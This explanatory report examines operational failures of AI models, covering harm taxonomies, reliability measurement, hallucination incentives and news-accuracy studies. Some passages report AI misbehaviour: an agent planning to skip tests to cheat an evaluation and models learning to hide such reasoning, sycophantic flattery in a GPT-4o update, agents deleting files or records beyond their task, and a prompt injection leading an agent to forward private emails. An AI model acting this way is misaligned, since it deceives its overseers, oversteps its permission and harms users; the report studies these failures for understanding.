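# Operational failures of AI models and whether users discount for them

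## What counts as an operational failure

An operational failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is behaviour, in real use, that departs from what somebody intended the system to do, when nobody was trying to cause harm. Examples include a chatbot inventing a fact and an agent (an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running code or changing files) deleting the wrong folder. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It is an open question which of the two deserves more attention, and whether operational failures do less damage than their number suggests because users already half expect them. The answers depend heavily on which events one counts.

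Suppose an insurer's support chatbot tells a customer that she can cancel her policy for a full refund within sixty days. The real limit is fourteen. She cancels on day forty and the insurer refuses to refund her, though a court might hold it to the chatbot's promise.

Three parties have a stake in that reply, and *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes them with a similar example. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot on its GPT-5 model for an insurance company, OpenAI is the developer, the insurance company is the deployer, and the company's customers are the users. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

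The insurer's chatbot can give the right limit, and may well do so for the next forty-nine customers. But it lacks reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system does a task correctly.

### Whose intention

Intended behaviour is what the developer, the deployer or the user meant the system to do. These three often want different things, but in the refund case they all wanted a correct answer, so the reply fails by all their standards.

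OpenAI (2025) works through several such conflicts in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In one example, a company has set up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints but not solutions, and a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep tutoring. If it solved the problem, the pupil would get what he asked for, but this would be an operational failure for the company. In another example, a company has instructed a library assistant to output any book in full. The model should still refuse, because OpenAI's rule on creators' rights takes precedence over the company's instruction.

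OpenAI settles these conflicts with what it calls a chain of command. Root rules, which come only from the Model Spec, override everything else. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them implicitly. For example, a user who asks for realistic pirate speech lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds on its models, so in most cases the developer is the deployer in Hoffmann's sense.

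A ranking of this sort determines whom the model should obey, but anyone who calls a response a "failure" must still specify whose intention the model departed from. The pupil who gets hints has a complaint about the tutoring company's policy, but the model has not malfunctioned.

A user's intention goes beyond the literal instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help cleaning up her desktop and finds that the model has deleted all the files. Her words arguably permitted this, but she did not intend it. The Model Spec directs the model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter.

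### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and keeps revising it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the August 18, 2026 revision, which added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI sorted the risks of its models into three groups. A model may pursue the wrong objective, as with the deleted files. It may understand the task but carry it out badly, such as by giving a wrong medication dose. Or it may do harm by following a harmful instruction. Misread tasks and botched execution are operational failures, while harm from following harmful instructions is mostly misuse.

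Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, its family of models. Claude has to weigh the wishes of three "principals": Anthropic (the developer), the operators who build on its models (the deployers), and the end users.

Both companies acknowledge that their models can depart from the text. In the preface to *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals and promises to report the gaps in places such as system cards, its reports on its models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives four reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a change in the text, can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and can never cover every situation that arises once millions of people use a model. A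 model can also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a situation unlike those it trained on.

OpenAI also tests its models on scenarios drawn from its Model Spec, and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise comes from judging older models against newer rules, and it wrote both the rules and the test. Because the test uses a small number of examples to cover as many rules as possible, the remaining 13% is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

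Publishing the Model Spec helps people tell bugs from intended behaviour, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for doing so. When training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the Model Spec so that they match. Behaviour that was a bug under one version can therefore be intended under a later one, so anyone comparing a model with the Model Spec has to check which version applied at the time.

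Both documents also leave a lot out. OpenAI's describes the model but not the other layers of the product, such as memory and monitoring, and it doesn't include every distinction in OpenAI's internal policies. Anthropic may give Claude additional guidelines on matters such as medical advice or cybersecurity requests, as long as they don't conflict with the constitution. The biggest omission is what the businesses and customers using the models want, because both documents state the developers' intentions. An insurer, for example, has to set its own refund limit, in instructions that its customers typically never see. The customer may never have written down what she wanted.

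### Six ways in which AI causes harm

Hoffmann's report helps distinguish operational failure from related concepts. She used more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive of harms and near misses, to identify six mechanisms by which AI use leads to harm. She then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the scheme still fitted newer cases. The insurer's chatbot could be involved in harm through any of the six mechanisms.

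| Mechanism | Hoffmann's meaning | With the insurer's chatbot | Operational failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | The developer builds a chatbot to misstate refund terms so that fewer customers claim | No |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm, against the developer's intentions | A swindler has the chatbot draft letters that pass for the insurer's | No |
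| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack brings about the harmful behaviour | An intruder makes the chatbot reveal other customers' details | No |
| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions, degrades or gives biased output | The chatbot invents the sixty-day refund | Yes |
| Failures of human oversight | The human half of a human-machine team fails to catch the problem | A clerk who approves each reply lets the sixty days through | The reply is; the clerk's lapse is a human failure |
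| Integration harm | A working system does harm because of the setting | The chatbot is accurate, but the insurer has closed its telephone line and some customers cannot claim | No |

Hoffmann's "AI failures" category is the closest to operational failure and was the most common mechanism in her sample. The two differ slightly because Hoffmann starts from harm, and an operational failure can be harmless. If the customer doubts the sixty days, looks up the terms and finds fourteen, the chatbot has still failed, but the event will almost certainly never reach a database. Incident records therefore mostly contain failures that nobody caught in time.

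Some operational failures go undetected for a long time. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, so its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

Failures of human oversight are harder to classify separately, because they usually involve an AI failure too. ETS, which ran an English test for British visa applicants, used voice recognition to catch candidates who had sent someone else in their place. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The flag rate was absurd and the reviewers accepted too many of the flags, and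 both failures are needed to explain the deportations that followed. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found the same combination in court cases where someone had submitted false information from a chatbot. The chatbot had hallucinated, meaning that it presented a falsehood as fact, and the person had not checked its output. The researchers judged that both failures were necessary for the harm.

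Li and colleagues count deliberate malicious use as a kind of failure, because their "failure modes" include the ways in which users bring about harm. Anyone who compares their count of failures with Hoffmann's has to take out the malicious cases first.

Integration harm is the easiest kind to mistake for malfunction. Starbucks introduced software that scheduled staff based on predicted store traffic. Workers' shifts changed constantly and at short notice, so they could not plan their lives or their incomes. The software did what Starbucks wanted, but the workers it hurt were not its developers, deployers or users in any useful sense, and its design did not reflect their intentions.

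### Two words with other meanings

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, "misuse" has meant overreliance since Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley published *Humans and Automation* in 1997. An operator misuses an automated system by trusting it too much and not monitoring it properly. They called the opposite error, neglecting automation that would have helped, "disuse". By their definition, the insurer's customer misused the chatbot when she believed it. In AI policy, "misuse" means using a system to cause harm deliberately, as the swindler did with his letters, so it doesn't describe her mistake. A reader who confuses the two senses can mistake evidence about trusting users for evidence about criminals. "Overreliance" is the safer word for accepting outputs that are wrong, as she did, and "underreliance" for rejecting outputs that are right.

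"Operational risk" causes a similar confusion. For AI systems it can mean the expected harm from operational failures, based on how likely and how severe they are. Banks have used the phrase for much longer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. External fraud is one of its standard categories. If a criminal uses AI to clone a customer's voice and persuades a clerk to make a transfer, the bank records an operational loss, while people in AI policy would call the same event misuse.

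So the banking definition covers more causes, but it counts only the bank's own losses and excludes damage to reputation. It leaves out the losses of a customer who follows a chatbot's bad advice and never complains. Loss figures from banking can therefore overstate or understate what AI failures cost.

### Four hard cases

Suppose users give higher ratings to replies that praise them, the developer trains on those ratings, and the model learns to flatter. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o went wrong in roughly this way in 2025. Users rewarded the compliments, but someone who asks whether her business plan is sound presumably wants an accurate answer. The developer's intention is easier to establish, because OpenAI says in its Model Spec that the model should act like a conscientious employee and not a sycophant who says yes to everything. By that standard the flattery is an operational failure,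 and a good example of training that accidentally teaches the wrong thing. If a developer had instead chosen flattery to keep people on its product longer, the model would be working as intended, and any harm would count as harm by design or integration harm, depending on the developer's aim.

If somebody plants an instruction on a web page to forward private emails, an agent that reads the page may forward them. This is one form of what security researchers call prompt injection. Hoffmann, who discusses prompt injection mainly as a way for users to get round a model's safeguards, classes it as an attack. OpenAI lists malicious instructions hidden in a website under misaligned goals, alongside the deleted desktop files. Under the definition, the event is an attack rather than an operational failure because somebody was trying to cause harm. The agent treated text on a web page as an order,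 although OpenAI gives such text no authority over its models. The same weakness can cause failures without an attacker. For example, an agent asked only to summarise a page of installation notes might delete the old version of the program because the notes advise readers to do so first. That failure is operational, because nobody meant any harm. Fixing the weakness reduces both kinds of event, so it is partly security work and partly reliability work.

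A correct answer can also end in harm. If a user asks how a common door lock works, gets an accurate explanation and uses it to burgle his neighbour, that is misuse. If the developer's rules called for a refusal, the model's answer departed from the developer's intention, but the burglar's purpose still makes the case misuse. Harm can occur too when people use a tool for an innocent purpose that it doesn't suit. NarxCare, an American system, gives doctors a score for each patient's risk with opioids, and its vendor stresses that the score should inform decisions, not replace them. Doctors who fear for their licences still rely on it heavily, and some patients struggle to get medicine they need. A perfectly accurate score could have this effect, so the case need not involve an operational failure. Hoffmann treats it as a failure of human oversight.

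The last case is a developer who finds before release that its model sometimes invents refund terms, and releases it anyway. A mild version of this is routine. OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to about three months ahead of the present, so it releases models knowing that they fall short of the text in places. In the refund case, the developer foresaw the invented terms but did not want or intend them, so each one is still an operational failure under the definition, though this may seem too lenient on the developer.

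### Does the distinction hide negligence?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Krueger (2023) objects to dividing AI harms into accidents and misuse. He was writing about existential risk, meaning catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but his reasoning applies just as well to refund terms. He argues that calling a harm an accident suggests that nobody could have predicted it. This absolves the people who built and released the technology, even though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from reckless and negligent deployment by people who don't want a catastrophe but will accept some risk of one for a large personal benefit, and competition pushes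 them to do so. He calls such risk "structural" and compares it to climate change.

Several commenters denied that "accident" has this meaning. John Wentworth associated the word with industrial accidents, where the risk is typically obvious but nobody has dealt with it. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse everyone, since calling a problem structural blames the system rather than any particular firm. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only take more care, while the incentives to take less care remain.

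Steven Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction for a different reason. He wrote that newcomers who hear about AI catastrophe tend to assume somebody must have wanted it, so there needs to be a way to say that the people who switched the system on did not. Rob Bensinger drew the line by what the developers intended and counted mixed cases as accidents. By his definition, a would-be dictator who loses control of his AI has had an accident, because what he wanted no longer affects the outcome.

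Krueger makes a fair case against the word "accident". Competent speakers disagree about whether it excuses anyone, which is a good reason to avoid it. He suggested that "unintentional" would be better in most instances, and "operational failure" also leaves open who is to blame. His objection to dividing all risk into accident and misuse is even stronger, and Byrnes accepted it for existential risk. If two countries' AI systems fight a war on their generals' orders and kill everyone in the crossfire, Byrnes would call that neither accident nor misuse. The Starbucks schedules are a small, real example of harm that fits neither category. So evidence of little misuse would not show that operational failures are the main problem, or vice versa.

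Harms can still be distinguished by whether someone intended them, and the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Hoffmann observes that when harm is intentional, investigators can identify and target a motivated actor. When a chatbot invents a refund, there is no such actor, and the remedies are testing, supervision and redress.

As Hoffmann says, purpose comes in degrees, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. She classes doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That evidence would usually be in companies' private records, so her rule probably counts somewhat too many cases as unintentional. If the insurer discovers that the false sixty-day promise sells policies and keeps the chatbot running for that reason, the promise has become intentional and the case is closer to harm by design. If it discovers the fault and merely delays the repair,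 it is negligent from that day on, but the false promises are still operational failures.

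## How often models get a task wrong, and why averages mislead

If an insurer tests its chatbot on fifty refund questions and finds one wrong answer, the 98% score doesn't show whether the chatbot would get the other forty-nine right again tomorrow, or whether it would repeat the mistake whenever somebody asks about that policy. A single average score mixes reliability with capability, which is whether a model can do a task at all.

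### Two models that are both right 80% of the time

Suppose a company tests two models, and each completes 80% of its tasks. One has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The other always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%. The company would have to run each task more than once to tell them apart.

| Measure | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
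| Average success on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 33% | 80% |

The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power. Researchers call the "at least once" measure pass@k and the "every time" measure pass^k, where k is the number of runs. The erratic model scores almost perfectly on pass@k, which is closer to a measure of capability, and poorly on pass^k, which is closer to a measure of reliability.

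The steady model is easier to use safely. If testing shows that it always gets joint policies wrong, the company can send those to a clerk and let the model handle the rest. With the erratic model, one success is little evidence that the next attempt will succeed, so someone has to check every result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that developers can debug failures and put guardrails around them when the same tasks fail every time, but not when the failing tasks change from run to run.

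But if the steady model has the refund limit wrong, it gives the wrong limit to every customer who asks, while the erratic model does so to one in five. Asking the steady model again produces the same error. A company could run the erratic model five times and take the most common answer, which would be right at least 94% of the time. For some work, such as code that has to pass a test, it could rerun the erratic model until the test passes. The steady model's advantage therefore depends on someone having found out where it fails, and on future tasks resembling the ones they tested.

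Real models fall in between. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest.

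### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, and adapted four dimensions of reliability to AI agents.

Consistency means that an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at similar cost. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task the agent always or never completes scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0. An agent that handles a refund request correctly in three of five identical runs scores 0.04. Over enough runs, the steady model would score 1 and the erratic model 0.36, although their averages are equal.

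Robustness means that performance holds up when something changes that shouldn't matter. A tool may time out, a database may return its columns in a new order, or a customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The score is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1.

Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Its two main parts are calibration and discrimination, which here describe the agent's confidence, not the user's. A calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that gets four in five answers right and reports 80% confidence in all of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and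 wrong answers.

The researchers define safety narrowly. They multiply how often an agent breaks a rule, such as one on refund amounts, by how much harm results, and subtract the product from 1. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with capability

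Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

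Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts and failed on others. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request.

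Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its overall success rate, improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates the tasks a model gets right from those it gets wrong, improved somewhat on the airline tasks, but stagnated on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

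The overall score probably understates progress a little. Most models were already near the maximum for coping with faults and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. The consistency score also penalises an agent that reaches the right refund by a different route each time, which might matter to an auditor but not to a customer. The low consistency of results is more worrying because neither of these scoring choices affects it.

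Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is also limited to two benchmarks. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. They found that accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, so some apparent model errors are actually errors in the test.

Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, which is how Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability will improve along with models. They accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent. How much the failures of current models matter depends on who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself.

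### How errors add up over a long task

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes a task of twenty independent steps only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.7% of steps right.

Steps are "independent" if success or failure at one doesn't affect the odds at any other, which is rarely true of real work. Without that assumption, the same 95% average per step can produce very different results. If nineteen steps always succeed and one always fails, the average is 95%, but the agent never finishes the task. If one run in twenty fails at every step and the rest succeed at every step, the average is still 95%, and the agent finishes 95% of the time.

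Language models' errors tend to cluster. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues built sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When shown the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so the models were apparently making later errors to stay consistent with earlier ones. These models are old, but the mechanism shows why an agent that misreads a policy in step two may also get the next ten steps wrong.

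Because errors cluster in this way, more tasks finish without errors than the calculated 36%, and the tasks that go wrong contain more errors. The calculation also counts every task with an error as a failure, but a coding agent can run its program, see it crash, fix the fault and still finish the task. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps therefore shows why long tasks are hard, but it poorly predicts how often an agent will complete them, so it is better to measure whole tasks.

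### METR's time horizons

METR measures how an AI agent's success varies with task length. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

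An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. Someone who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50% has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. The 16-hour figure is uncertain because METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its existing tasks. After the expansion that METR (2026) announced in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more.

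Models can also rank differently on the two horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was first estimated, in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest published up to then. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly shorter than the 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The five-minute difference could easily be noise, but Opus 4.5's large lead at 50% had disappeared at 80%.

Many businesses would want a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. As a rough illustration, a standard logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale that passes through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours reaches 99% at just under four minutes. The true figure could be quite different, since nobody has tested the curve that far out, but it is unlikely to be close to 16 hours.

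Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This second-hand figure presumably refers to tasks the model completes 50% of the time.

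The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons also look shorter in ordinary work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates again varied widely around these averages. Agents succeeded 79% of the time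 at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He says that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing and is widest at 80% success. He is right that a 16-hour horizon does not guarantee that a model can do 16 hours of office work. But METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. OpenAI also counts a task as a success only if nobody had to step in, and it estimates human time differently from METR. The chart can be accurate for METR's tasks and still be a poor guide to a particular workplace.

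### Why models answer when they are unsure

Many wrong answers come from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of one of the team and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, attribute such answers to the two main stages of training.

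In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has learned the statistics of its text well will still get some of these facts wrong, even if everything in the text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

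The proof compares producing valid statements with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that can reliably produce valid statements could also be used to recognise them, so producing them is at least as hard. Subject to some correction terms, the rate at which a model produces errors is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a test made up of half valid statements and half errors.

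This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A system could answer from a fixed list of facts and say "I don't know" to everything else. Later training, which refines a model's behaviour, could teach it to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer gets one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

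Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. They pick a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold.

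For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) Suppose the insurer's chatbot has 60% confidence that the refund limit is sixty days. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so answering is better. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. Without a penalty, answering would be better in all three cases.

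The argument that common tests reward guessing is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much hallucination results. Developers also train models for goals other than benchmark scores. Rabanser and colleagues found improved calibration, which suggests that training can already reduce overconfidence. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model is more confident in its good answers than in its bad ones. A model that is 80% confident about everything would answer every question at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 and none at t = 0.9. Searching the web helps with missing facts, but when it finds nothing conclusive, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

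### Error rates for news questions

The largest study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), dates from October 2025. The European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages with common questions, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. Journalists then reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them (DW, 2025).

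The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Issues included bad sourcing, such as attributing a claim to an outlet that hadn't made it, and presenting opinion or satire as fact, so 45% is not the share of answers that contained a false statement. Sourcing was the most common problem and affected 31% of answers. This average is also misleading, because the rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. ASIS International reports that 81% of answers had at least one problem when lesser ones are included.

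ASIS International reports that the share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study in February 2025 to 37% eight months later, which is still high. Both studies used the same criteria. Developers have since replaced most of the models, so 45% is a poor estimate for today's assistants. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025).

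*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a newer but smaller test with harder questions. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

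The remaining quarter isn't comparable with the EBU's 45%. NPR built a falsehood into its questions and checked whether the answer corrected it, while the EBU used ordinary questions and counted many kinds of fault. Some of NPR's cases are also only borderline operational failures, since a government planted the falsehood.

### Error rates for everyday factual questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started to measure how chatbots' answers to factual questions change from day to day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Full Fact asked the five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, which would come to about 7,700 answers. The questions were about practical matters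 such as whether voters need identification.

The answers were usually right, but not consistently. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days but wrongly answered 2022 on others. An erratic model fails in this way, and a single day's test could have missed the error. Other errors came from outdated information. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

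Full Fact has run a separate trial in which reporters ask several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims the charity is about to debunk. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. In one case, several chatbots identified an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. The figure is a count, not a rate, and the questions were ones already confusing people online. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own article, but people who had asked earlier had already received the wrong answer.

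### Whether errors have become rarer and harder to spot

Errors have become less common in tests that were repeated in roughly the same form, such as the BBC's news questions and OpenAI's research tasks. But users may not meet fewer errors in total, because people give better models harder work. An OpenAI researcher who moves from two-hour tasks in March to eight-hour tasks in October would see the agent's unaided success rate rise only from 23% to 35%, although the agent has improved much more than that.

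It is less clear whether the remaining errors are harder to spot. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* argues that they are, relying mostly on expert opinion. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" whose makers optimise for things other than truth, such as speed and user satisfaction. The article also describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted medical notes often left out important details, such as how long a patient had experienced a symptom. Such omissions are hard to spot in a well-written note because nothing in it is false.

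One error in Full Fact's results looks sound. On August 4, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to August 1. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals of August 1, which a reader would notice only by reconstructing the calculation. Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, said chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet.

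OpenAI reports a similar problem with agents, where work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Together with the weak discrimination on GAIA, this makes it plausible that a model's remaining errors have few warning signs. It doesn't show that newer models' errors have fewer warning signs than older models' errors did, since older chatbots also stated falsehoods fluently. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable readers errors from old and new models and count how many they caught.

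## When models act outside their instructions

A model can do its task correctly and still fail by taking actions nobody asked for. An agent asked to correct one customer's record might correct it and then delete forty others that looked like duplicates. Unlike a chatbot that invents a refund limit, this agent has done its task, so a better score at correcting records wouldn't rule out the deletions.

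Models act outside their instructions for three main reasons. Training may have rewarded a proxy for what the developer wanted, the instructions may have omitted a limit, or the model may have met conditions that nobody tested. These causes often combine. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries that treats an accident as a chain of causes. A flaw in training or design makes an agent prone to a fault, the circumstances of its use trigger the fault, and the agent then misreads the situation or chooses badly. One incident can therefore have several correct explanations, and each may point to a different person who could have prevented it.

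### Training that rewards a stand-in for the goal

After pretraining, developers refine a model with reinforcement learning. They give it a prompt, score the responses it writes, and adjust it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers can't measure helpfulness directly, so the score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model learns to raise this score, even when doing so isn't what the developer wanted.

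Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is sound. A candid reply scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6. The flattering reply wins whenever the weight on accuracy is below 62.5%, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which behaviour the training encourages.

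Coding agents have a similar problem, because developers often score them by whether their programs pass a set of tests. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests. A model penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide the reasoning and cheat anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later.

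The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward flattery worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

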